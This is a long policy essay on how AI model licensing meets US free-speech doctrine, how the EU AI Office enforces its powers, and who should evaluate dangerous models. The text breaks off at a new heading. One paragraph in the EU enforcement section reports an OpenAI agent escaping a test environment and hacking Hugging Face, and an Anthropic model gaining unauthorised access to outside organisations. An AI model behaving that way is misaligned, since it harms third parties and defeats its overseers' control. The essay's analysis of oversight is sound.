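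A training run doesn't communicate anything to anyone while it is happening, and the government may regulate a data centre's electricity or safety without raising a free-speech problem. But governments can also suppress speech by controlling what people need to produce it. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the ink and paper newspapers used. Because each publisher's first $100,000 of ink and paper was exempt, only 11 publishers owed any tax in 1974, and one of them paid about two thirds of the total. The Court worried that a tax on so few newspapers could be used against them.

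A compute threshold also applies to a few companies, so a developer could cite that case against a training licence. The government could reasonably answer that large training runs have a particular connection to dangerous abilities, whereas using more ink doesn't make a newspaper more dangerous. A complete moratorium like the one California legislators proposed in December 2026 would be more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. Mark and Scher warn that if the First Amendment protects AI development, an outright ban starts to resemble a classic prior restraint.

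Users' rights are strongest against a licence requirement for releasing a model, because it restricts something the public would otherwise receive. The security case for the requirement is also strong, since nobody can recall published weights. A licence is easier to defend than a permanent ban because the developer can get permission, but it also gives an official the power to refuse.

### Limits on the licensing official

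In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), an Ohio city had let its mayor grant or refuse permits for newspaper vending boxes on city pavements and add any conditions he considered necessary and reasonable. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment didn't allow him that much discretion, even without evidence that he had abused it. It also held that the newspaper could challenge the law without applying for a permit.

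The Court reasoned that a publisher that depends on an official's goodwill may censor itself, and that without fixed criteria a judge can't easily tell a legitimate refusal from a political one. Both problems also arise when an AI developer seeks approval for its next model. But *Lakewood* applies only if a licence has a close enough connection to expression, and the Court gave building permits as an example of licences that are rarely used for censorship. *Lakewood* won't help an AI developer if judges think a model licence is more like a building permit than a newspaper licence.

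*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) deals with procedure. Maryland required cinemas to submit films to a board of censors, and Ronald Freedman showed one without doing so. The Supreme Court held that such a system was constitutional only with these safeguards:

- **A short deadline.** Within a brief, fixed period, the censor must either issue the licence or go to court to stop the film.
- **Prompt court review.** A judge must decide quickly, and any ban before that decision may only preserve the existing situation for a short time.
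- **The burden on the censor.** The government must prove that the film is unprotected, so the exhibitor doesn't have to prove that it is harmless.

The Court later relaxed these requirements for permits that don't depend on content. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), campaigners for legal marijuana challenged a rule requiring a permit for events of more than 50 people in city parks. Officials had to decide within 28 days and could refuse only for listed reasons, such as a conflicting booking or damage to the park. The justices unanimously held that the city didn't have to follow *Freedman*'s procedures, since it wasn't judging what anyone would say. But it did need standards clear enough to guide officials and let a court review their decisions.

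A release licence based only on hacking tests might qualify for this more relaxed treatment. One based on a model's written answers about viruses is closer to film censorship, and one that also tests for "ideological content" is closer still. An agency that combines all three tests in one review could therefore lose the more relaxed treatment that the hacking test alone might have received.

*FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990) offers a possible compromise. Dallas required licences for sexually oriented businesses, and three justices thought the city had to decide by a deadline and allow prompt court review, but didn't have to start the lawsuit itself. They reasoned that a business with so much at stake would sue if refused a licence. That is doubtful for frontier developers, which need the government's goodwill for their next release. If they are afraid to sue, a court may never review a refusal unless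 the law requires the government to bring the case.

### When a threshold is too vague

The vagueness doctrine comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process, so it applies even if a model isn't speech. A law is too vague if ordinary people can't tell what it prohibits, or if it has so few standards that it encourages discriminatory enforcement. Judges demand more precision from laws that restrict speech or impose criminal penalties than from laws that regulate business.

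The gun-file case shows that a law isn't necessarily vague because it depends on a fact that is difficult to prove. New Jersey's law covers digital instructions that "may be used" to program a printer to make a firearm. Defense Distributed argued that a file useful to one programmer may be useless to another. Krause disagreed because the law depended on what a file could do, not on the user's skill.

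By that reasoning, a law against releasing models that can break into a specified test network is probably clear enough, even if experts disagree about a particular result. A law against models that pose an "unacceptable risk" is much less likely to be clear enough, because it doesn't specify which fact officials must prove. But Defense Distributed's losing argument would be stronger in an AI case, because a model's score can depend heavily on the harness, as it did on ARC-AGI-3. Unless the law or the agency's rules fix the test setup, a developer can't know whether its model legally counts as having a capability.

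A developer that isn't allowed to see a classified threshold has no notice of it. This probably doesn't make Executive Order 14409 unconstitutional, because its review is formally voluntary and carries no penalty. If Congress turned the same threshold into a binding rule, officials would at least have to tell developers what it was before punishing them for crossing it.

### Should a licence carry these protections anyway?

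In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (October 2026), Vagle considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections without waiting for the Supreme Court to settle the question.

Suppose a law barred anyone from publishing or selling access to a frontier model without a permit from the Commerce Department, which could refuse if it believed that release would harm national security. The department would have no deadline, and developers couldn't appeal to a court. If weights and outputs aren't speech, a court might well uphold this law, and officials could hold up a critic's model indefinitely. If either is speech, the permit system has the same defects that the Ninth Circuit panel found in *Bernstein*. A developer could challenge the whole system under *Lakewood* without applying for a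 permit, and if it won, the government could lose its power over dangerous models as well as safe ones. This kind of permit is therefore a poor choice for people worried about either security or censorship.

If Congress added published criteria and the *Freedman* safeguards, it could use the timetable the Supreme Court approved in *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), a case about obscene pictures seized by customs officers. The government had 14 days to go to court, and the court had 60 days to decide. On that schedule, an agency could hold a model for up to 74 days, long enough to examine it properly. That is much longer than Anthropic's 18-day order or OpenAI's 13-day preview, so it would still hurt a developer. But the developer would know the latest date the hold could end, and the agency would have to justify the hold to a judge.

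The burden of proof is the hardest part to copy from film censorship, because a wrongly released model could help cause a pandemic, while a wrongly licensed film does limited damage. In the earlier example of 100 models, only about a third of those that failed a single test were dangerous, so an agency could not use that test alone to show that a flagged model was more likely than not to be dangerous. Counting only models that also failed the second, independent test would raise the share to about 80 percent and meet the burden, but the agency would miss more of the dangerous models. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring less proof for a short hold than for a long one. It could also require the government to prove only that a model has a dangerous ability, not that someone will misuse it.

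A court reviewing a model could consider secret evidence, as Judge Warren did in the *Progressive* case. Secrecy would make it harder for the developer to respond, but a judge would at least see the test results.

Officials might also avoid a permit system with strong protections by making informal requests instead, as they did with OpenAI. The protections help only if the government has to use the formal system when it wants to stop a release. They would still allow quick action in an emergency. On this timetable, Lutnick could still have stopped Fable on June 12, but he would have had to take his evidence to a judge by June 26.

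## How does the European Union limit its own AI regulator?

The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission, the EU's executive body, to demand an AI developer's documents, inspect its model, fine it and have the model taken off the market. The act restrains these powers mostly through procedure. The Commission normally has to give reasons, let the developer respond, and defend its decision in court if the developer sues. The act does less to limit which models these powers cover, because its definitions are broad. Developers have the least protection in an emergency. The powers took effect on August 2, 2026. By early December the Commission had publicly used only the mildest, the request for information.

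### From training run to "systemic risk"

Suppose a developer realises on March 1 that a model it is training will use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold at which Article 51 of the AI Act presumes systemic risk. Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the European Commission, so the deadline is March 15 even if training continues until summer.

In the same notification, the developer can argue that, "exceptionally", the model's specific characteristics mean it doesn't present systemic risks. The Commission's 2025 guidelines call for arguments based on the model's capabilities (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). For example, a developer whose training run went badly might show that the model performs far below the leading ones. The developer has the burden of proof, and the Commission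 decides whether the arguments are "sufficiently substantiated". Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

The Commission can also place a model below 10^25 FLOP in the same class. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*, a law firm's copy of the criteria, lists seven things the Commission must consider: the number of parameters, the training data, the training compute, the types of input and output, test results and autonomy, reach among businesses, and the number of end users. The law presumes a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. But the list has no weights or pass mark, so the Commission can stress whichever criterion fits the model it is assessing, and it can also amend the list.

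A designated developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision. If it thinks the Commission was wrong from the start, it has to sue in the EU's General Court within about two months.

A developer whose model is classified must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, but it can still release the model. Those duties are fairly light for a company that can afford such a training run, which is a good reason to accept some false alarms at this stage. They may be a much heavier burden for a small developer whose model the Commission designates because it is popular.

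### Definitions that compare models with each other

Article 3(65) of the act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact may come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. High-impact capabilities are capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced of these models.

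The second definition compares a model with its rivals instead of with a fixed level of danger. The Commission can therefore classify a model without showing that it could help anyone build a weapon. A model that leads in January may also be well behind its rivals by December without having become any safer. The compute presumption partly fixes this, because a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP stays above that threshold however good its rivals become.

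Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the act uses systemic risk as a stand-in for uncertainty about what these models will do, not as a concrete threshold for intervention. Carey cites a taxonomy of thirteen potential causes of systemic risk and fifty supporting factors, and objects that the act classifies a model as either having systemic risk or not, with no levels in between. Developers also determine much of the term's meaning through their own risk assessments. Carey still considers regulation essential. The legislators faced a difficult task, because a closed list of dangers written in 2023 might have missed later ones.

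Some of the risks concern a model's output. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. If an official called a chatbot's political answers manipulative, the developer could argue in court that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects freedom of expression, also binds the Commission.

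Critics also worry about the Commission's power to move the 10^25 threshold, but this power is hard to use against a single company because a new threshold applies to everyone. The Commission has to make the change through a public "delegated act", and either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can veto it within three months (or six, if they extend the period). The Commission can designate a single model without a delegated act or the possibility of such a veto.

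### A panel that can raise an alarm but not stop one

A panel of sixty outside experts advises the European Commission. The Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists the members, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Under Article 90, the panel can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the Commission's AI department, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The alert must set out the facts and reasons for the suspicion.

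The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of the panel's members to support an alert, or 31 if all sixty seats are filled. A request for information from a developer needs the support of a third of the members, but the AI Office can refuse to pass the request on.

The expert panel's alerts help protect the public if the Commission ignores a danger, but they do less to protect a developer if the Commission invents one, because it can designate a model without an alert. It also doesn't have to act on the alerts it receives. The experts can't be employees of AI developers or have contracts with them that could compromise their independence, and they publish their declarations of interest. The experts are less independent of the Commission, which appoints them for renewable two-year terms and whose staff run the panel's secretariat.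 But it can dismiss them only on limited grounds, such as a conflict of interest or a breach of confidentiality.

### Inspection, recall and fines

Once a model is on the EU market, the Commission has several ways to act against its developer:

| Step | Who decides | Standard | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Commission | Necessary to assess compliance | Ask for more time |
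| Evaluation of the model | AI Office, after consulting a board of national representatives | Documents are insufficient, or a systemic risk needs investigating | Object to the outside experts |
| Order to reduce a risk | Commission | "Serious and substantiated concern" after an evaluation | Offer binding commitments |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Commission | "Necessary and appropriate" | Sue to annul the decision |
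| Emergency measure | Commission | Urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the act | Sue, and ask the court to suspend the measure |
| Fine | Commission | Intentional or negligent breach | Answer preliminary findings, then contest the amount in court |

The first two steps have useful formal limits. Under Article 91, a request for information must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and under Article 92, a demand for access to a model must give reasons. But the access can be very wide, because the Commission's procedural rules of July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, allow it to ask for the weights, the source code and everything the company's own employees can access.

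The rules also let the Commission require a developer to stop logging the testers' activity. This keeps the developer from learning the test questions, but also from checking how many attempts the testers made or what harness they used. A developer can question an outside expert's independence, but the Commission may end the appointment on that ground only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert is not independent.

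Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk only if it has a serious concern based on an evaluation, but the article sets no such condition for a recall, which is far more drastic. EU judges would probably make up for this partly by applying the principle of proportionality, which requires an authority to choose the least burdensome measure that works. The article calls all these measures "requests", but a developer that refuses one can be fined.

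Under Article 101, fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For any company with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million. A start-up with €20 million in turnover could in theory lose three quarters of it, although the fine must be proportionate. Before imposing a fine, the Commission sends the developer its preliminary findings. The developer has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. It also gets the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and experts can usually see more of the file, but not the Commission's internal documents.

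The Court of Justice of the European Union, which includes the General Court, can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. It can annul a designation or recall but can't replace it with its own decision. Judges tend to defer to the Commission on complex technical questions, but they check that its facts are accurate and support its conclusion. A lawsuit doesn't automatically suspend the Commission's decision, and the court rarely suspends one because of financial loss alone.

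### The emergency route

The July 2026 rules let the Commission order "interim measures" before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest covered by the AI Act, and the Commission must make an initial finding that the developer has broken the act. The provision doesn't mention a prior hearing or an expiry date for the measures.

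AI developers also have the procedural rights in the EU's general product-safety rules where the act itself doesn't go far enough, according to Springlex, an online copy of the act. Those rules normally give a company ten working days to respond before an authority takes a measure against it. In an emergency, the authority can act first, but it must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure. A developer might also argue that the Commission had no authority to create this emergency power in rules meant to govern procedure. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it seek a restriction.

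This route is the closest to the US order that took Fable offline, but it requires more from the official. The Commission would have to identify a duty that Anthropic appeared to have broken and explain the urgency in a decision that a court could review. Distrust of the company, or a general belief that its model was too powerful, wouldn't be enough. However, the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk is so broad that an official can often find some apparent failure, which weakens the requirement.

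### A political body as enforcer

The AI Office is legally part of the European Commission, not an independent agency, according to a definition reproduced in Springlex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission's members are politicians, one from each of the 27 member states. They also promote European AI companies and negotiate trade with the United States, so they could have reasons to treat an American developer too harshly or too gently.

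A commissioner has used a technology law to apply pressure before. In August 2024, hours before Elon Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X, Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market, published a letter reminding Musk of X's duties under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission said that Breton hadn't agreed the letter's timing or wording with its president or his fellow commissioners. A commissioner can therefore make a threat without the others' agreement, even though shared decision-making can stop one commissioner from imposing a fine.

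The AI Office also prefers to settle matters informally. The European Commission says it prefers to start with private "technical compliance dialogues" and may use formal powers when these aren't sufficient. Talks can solve a problem faster than a legal case, but outsiders can't see what officials ask for. Christoph (2026) adds in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Commission promises more trust to companies that sign its voluntary code of practice and expects to send more requests to those that don't, such as Meta. A regulator can reasonably look harder at a company that hasn't explained how it complies, but this makes the code somewhat less voluntary.

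Limited staff increase the office's discretion because it has to choose which cases to pursue. Before the powers took effect, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that 40 people there worked on AI safety.

### The first cases

The Commission's first reported use of its powers came within weeks. In September, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed requests to selected developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that she didn't name the developers, and that she said the Commission had left out some companies because it was already in close contact with them. Leaving them out is a sensible way to save effort, but nobody outside the Commission can check whether it applied this approach fairly.

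On October 14, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. During the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen said the office's requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

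*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a December 4 Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

These inquiries have an obvious safety reason, and there is no public evidence of a political one. But both companies had disclosed their incidents themselves. If the Commission pursues only developers that admit to problems, others will have a reason not to disclose theirs, so it also needs to look for undisclosed incidents.

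### Does the act cover a test that goes wrong?

The companies' best defence may be the act's research exemption. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that the act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". Several lawyers think this exemption covers the incidents because both happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

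The wording supports the lawyers if the model was unreleased at the time, but the word "before" works against them if the company was testing a model it already sold. The Commission can also point out that developers must notify it as soon as they know a model will cross the threshold, which may be months before release. It is hard to see why the law would require that if it did not concern models still in development.

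A developer can also place a model on the market by building it into its own product or service, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Some purely internal uses are exempt, but not those of models with systemic risk. This strengthens the Commission's case for authority over a model that a company uses in its own business, but it does less for the case over one that has only been run in tests.

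The security case for a broad reading is strong, because an agent that breaks into another company's computers does the same damage whether or not its developer has released it. But that reading would also let officials inspect experiments that may never lead to a product. If the Commission imposes a fine, the Court of Justice can decide whether that reading is correct, and it doesn't defer to the Commission on what the law means.

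### The cost in time

By December 6, the Commission had held its powers for 126 days without announcing a formal proceeding over incidents from the summer. The US government took Fable offline within hours of its order and restored it 18 days later. Under the ordinary European procedure, Anthropic would have known which duty it had allegedly broken and could have answered the evidence before any fine. But that procedure would have been far too slow if Fable had really been about to help foreign spies.

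Cases under the Digital Services Act suggest how long a contested AI case might last. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, of €120 million, two years later. Court review can add about two more years. The retailer Zalando sued over its designation under the same law in June 2023 and lost in September 2025. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, lost its challenge to a similar designation under another EU law in eight months, but only because the court used a fast-track procedure.

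Delay can also hurt a developer that has done nothing wrong. The Commission has five years from the alleged breach to impose a fine, but each new step restarts the five-year period, up to a normal limit of ten years in total. A developer could release many newer models while the Commission was still investigating the first.

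## Who should judge whether a model is too dangerous to release?

No existing body can do this job well alone. It requires the technical skill to test the model and, for some threats, classified evidence about who might misuse it. The people who decide should also have little to gain by pleasing politicians or AI companies. Intelligence agencies have the best classified evidence but answer to the president. Many of the most skilled testers have worked for AI companies or depend on them for income. Judges are independent of politicians and the companies but can't test a model. Dividing the job among several bodies would offset some of these weaknesses, but in June 2026 the Supreme Court made it much harder to protect any US regulator from the president.

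| Body | Expertise | Access to secret evidence | Distance from politicians | Distance from companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agency, such as the NSA | Strong on hacking, weaker on other dangers | Best | Poor | Good |
| Technical body in a ministry, such as CAISI | Broad, but with few staff | Limited by security clearances | Poor | Fair, because it needs their cooperation |
| Commission with protected members | Must be hired | Good, once members have clearances | Good in principle, now poor in the US | Fair |
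| Licensed private evaluators | Strong, but few exist | Poor | Good, unless officials control the licences | Poor if companies choose and pay them |
| Court | Poor, relies on witnesses | Good | Best | Good |

The National Security Agency (NSA), whose director applies the classified threshold under the June 2026 order, also has a conflict of interest. It breaks into foreign networks, so it has uses for a model that finds software flaws, and it may prefer to keep some of those flaws secret. The president can also fire the NSA's director at will. President Trump fired General Timothy Haugh from the post in April 2025, after the activist Laura Loomer urged him to.

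American federal judges hold office for life, and they can handle secrets. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has approved spying requests in secret since the 1970s, though it usually hears only the government's side. But a judge has to rely on tests that somebody else ran, so a court is better at checking another body's finding than at making the first one.

### The American testers in 2026

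CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, is the closest thing to a national evaluator. In May 2026 it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and said it had renegotiated its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. A source in Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* said officials soon told CAISI to take the announcement down while the White House worked out its AI order. The order the White House later issued didn't mention CAISI.

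The government kept using CAISI anyway. CAISI tested GPT-5.6, and it reviewed Fable 5's new safeguards before Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the export controls, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports. Its experts could help clear the model, but the decision was Lutnick's, and no law required him to ask for their opinion or follow it.

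CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, reportedly lost the job after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute took over temporarily (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). CAISI still had no permanent leader in November (Associated Press, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

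The center has also moved closer to the president. By October it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, described a plan for three of the center's senior officials to report to the White House science adviser and the National Cyber Director. A White House official said coordination with Commerce had been difficult. Some observers think the move could bring the center more influence and money, while critics fear that officials will soften or suppress its findings. Outsiders can't easily tell which is happening, because the center has stopped publishing its evaluations.

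The agencies the June order does name are short of staff or relevant expertise. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), an analysis by a legal institute critical of the administration, reports that the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. The White House proposed cutting CISA's budget by a further $700 million. The Treasury knows how to protect banks but has little expertise in the other risks of AI.

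### How legislators build independence

Legislators usually try to protect a regulator in four ways. They give its leaders fixed terms that outlast an election, and let the president remove them only for cause, such as neglect of duty or misconduct. They may let it collect fees, so that a hostile government can't defund it through the annual budget. They can require it to publish its methods, so that outsiders can repeat a test and see whether the agency treated one company differently.

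Each protection has a weakness. A fixed term without removal protection only limits how long someone can stay in office. A president can leave seats empty, appoint loyalists or rely on acting heads who hope for the permanent job. Fees from the companies can make an agency reluctant to upset them. Published methods don't help much if the agency keeps the results secret.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American radio and television stations, shows how such protections hold up under pressure. It has five members with staggered five-year terms, no more than three from one party, and the law forbids it to censor broadcasts. Its statute doesn't expressly require the president to have cause to remove a commissioner, though many lawyers long assumed that he needed it. Stations need the commission's approval to renew their licences or change owners, which it grants based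 on the "public interest", a standard about as vague as a rule against models that pose an "unacceptable risk".

Presidents recognized long ago that licensing could be used against critics. In September 1972, while *The Washington Post* was investigating Watergate, a White House tape recorded President Nixon saying that the paper would have trouble renewing its television licences. Groups that included his associates then challenged the licences of the company's two Florida stations. The company kept both, but its publisher, Katharine Graham, later wrote that defending them had cost more than a million dollars.

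The FCC has sometimes stood up to a president. In 2017 Trump suggested that NBC should lose its licences over its news reports. Ajit Pai, a Republican whom Trump had made chairman, replied that the FCC couldn't revoke a licence because of a particular newscast. In 2018 the commissioners voted unanimously to send a merger between the broadcasters Sinclair and Tribune, which Trump favoured, to a hearing, and this effectively ended the deal.

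In 2025 the same commission behaved very differently under a new chairman, Brendan Carr. He revived complaints against ABC, CBS and NBC that his predecessor had dismissed days earlier, but not a similar filing against a Fox station. The CBS complaint was about the editing of an interview with Kamala Harris, which Trump was also suing the network over. CBS's owner, Paramount, needed the FCC's approval to merge with the film company Skydance. Paramount paid $16 million to settle Trump's lawsuit in early July, and the FCC approved the merger two to one about three weeks later. Skydance had promised to appoint an ombudsman to review complaints of bias. Carr denied that the settlement affected the approval, and nobody has published proof that it did.

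That September, Carr objected to a monologue by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel and said on a podcast, "We can do this the easy way or the hard way." Nexstar owned many ABC stations and needed FCC approval for a $6.2 billion merger. Within hours of Carr's remark, it said it would stop showing Kimmel's programme, and ABC suspended the programme. Carr said the companies had made their own business decisions. Many people protested, including the Republican senator Ted Cruz, who compared Carr's words to a mafia threat, and ABC brought Kimmel back within a week. In December Carr told a Senate committee that the FCC wasn't an independent agency, and the commission removed the word "independent" from its website the same day.

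The FCC's structure didn't change between 2018 and 2025, so its members' willingness to resist must have mattered a great deal. The structure also does little to prevent informal threats, since Carr didn't need a vote to make one on a podcast. His words had force because the commission has power over mergers and licences. An AI evaluator would be less dangerous if it had no such powers unrelated to evaluation. CAISI has none itself, but it belongs to the department that can order a developer's model offline with an "is informed" letter.

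### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changed

In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The statute allowed him to remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and he didn't allege any of these. ABA Journal describes the dismissals as part of a wider effort to replace perceived liberals at independent agencies with loyalists. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

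On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the president, six to three, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, that officials who use this power act on his behalf, and that voters can hold him responsible for them only if he can remove them. The Court overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had limited the president's power to remove FTC commissioners. It added that agencies independent of the president often become more subservient to Congress rather than neutral experts. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that the Constitution doesn't mention removal and that the ruling upset more than a century of practice.

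The majority's argument about responsibility has some force when applied to dangerous AI. If a released model helps someone cause a disaster, voters can punish a president but not a commissioner they have never heard of. But if the president can fire commissioners for refusing to block a critic's model, he can get the finding he wants without giving an order that anyone can challenge.

Congress can probably no longer stop the president from firing members of an AI commission without cause if the commission regulates developers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Supreme Court treated issuing rules for private parties, deciding cases against them and suing them on the government's behalf as executive power. A commission that blocked the release of models would almost certainly be exercising that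 power.

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is an exception. On the same day, the Court upheld limits on the president's power to fire its governors because of its "distinct historical tradition", which goes back to the country's first national banks. The vote was 5–4, and Governor Lisa Cook can keep her job while lower courts consider Trump's attempt to fire her, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). A new AI agency couldn't claim a comparable history.

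Congress still has other options. The Congressional Research Service mentions Senate confirmation, procedural rules, a minimum number of members for a decision, and a requirement for more than a bare majority. The details of a voting rule would matter a lot. For example, if a five-member commission needs four votes to block a model, three members from the president's party can't block one alone, even if the president fires the other two. But if the law instead required two thirds of the members *in office*, those three could block any model after the firings.

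The drawback of this protection is that a president could also paralyse the commission by firing members, and then nobody could stop a dangerous model. If the law instead required the commission's approval for every release, the same paralysis would keep every new model off the market. Legislators therefore have to decide both how many votes the commission needs and what happens when it can't act.

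Congress could also create a body that tests models and publishes the results but can't order anyone to do anything. The Court acknowledged that not every office Congress creates carries executive power. It also left open whether Congress can still protect "inferior officers", who work under an agency head, from being fired, so a law protecting CAISI's director might survive. Congress could instead put the testers in the legislative branch. The president can't fire the head of that branch's Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, during the head's 15-year term. But in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Court held that an official whom Congress can remove can't carry out the laws, so such a body couldn't block a model either.

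So far Congress has done less than this. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to give CAISI a basis in law and authorise its funding. A law would make it harder for a later administration to abolish the center, but wouldn't by itself prevent the White House from influencing its findings.

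### Private evaluators and the problem of choosing them

Private evaluators can stay independent of the president more easily than any federal agency can. Keeping them independent of the companies is difficult because the companies have the models and most of the money. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published two days before the government took Fable and Mythos offline, addresses this problem. It would require the largest developers to engage at least one qualified evaluator regularly, starting within six months of enactment. The evaluator would examine risks from biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated AI research.

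The independence rule bars the evaluator from having any financial interest in the developer and requires the individuals involved to be free of major conflicts. The evaluator would have access to the developer's most capable models and unredacted risk reports, and could expect reasonable answers to its questions. It would then publish a review of whether the developer's analysis was rigorous and its redactions justified, and state whether it disagreed with the developer's overall risk estimate. The evaluator would have to protect trade secrets and national security information, but could otherwise write freely, including about how the developer had treated it.

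The right to complain in public is valuable because a company could otherwise delay access for weeks and then advertise that an outside evaluator had found nothing. The independence rule is weaker than it looks, because an evaluator with no shares in a company still has a financial reason to please it if the company pays for the evaluation and decides whether to hire the evaluator again.

Anthropic acknowledges that companies may go "evaluator shopping", looking for the least demanding evaluator. This can defeat the system even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators each have an independent 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous ability. If the developer has to use one chosen at random, the ability goes unnoticed 20 percent of the time. If it can quietly try all five and publish only the most favourable review, that review will miss the ability 67 percent of the time (1 −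 0.8^5).

The framework suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on predefined criteria and randomly assign the highest-rated ones to developers, particularly in high-stakes cases. An industry fund or the government could pay the evaluators so that none depends on a single client. The framework would require developers to hire an evaluator, but it offers these other measures only as options. A legislature that adopted only the requirement would do little to stop developers from shopping for lenient evaluators.

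There is good evidence from pollution auditing that it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported illegal emissions as just within the limit. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment in which some plants were instead randomly assigned auditors paid from a central pool. Other inspectors sometimes rechecked these auditors' readings. The auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report a false pass, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show the effect of random assignment alone. Rechecking is also harder for AI, because two competent testers can disagree about a model's abilities, whereas a chimney's emissions have a true value.

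Random assignment works poorly with only two or three evaluators, because a company would soon be assigned the same one again and both sides would expect this. Evaluators also recruit from the companies they examine, because few other people have the skills. Anthropic suggests waiting periods before an evaluator's staff can take a job with a developer, which would help but might make it harder for evaluators to recruit.

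Officials would still have some power over the process if private evaluators judged the models. In the version of the framework that restrains officials most, an agency couldn't act on its own view of a model's danger. It could seek a remedy only if required reports were missing, the evaluator was biased or unqualified, the evaluator had too little time or access, or a risk assessment found a significant danger of catastrophe despite the safeguards. But a hostile official could still declare that the evaluator who cleared a critic's model was unqualified. If the agency also licensed or rated evaluators, they might learn which findings it preferred. Fixed-term licences and ratings published before an evaluator takes a case would make retaliation against evaluators easier to spot.

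### OpenAI's evaluator without a veto

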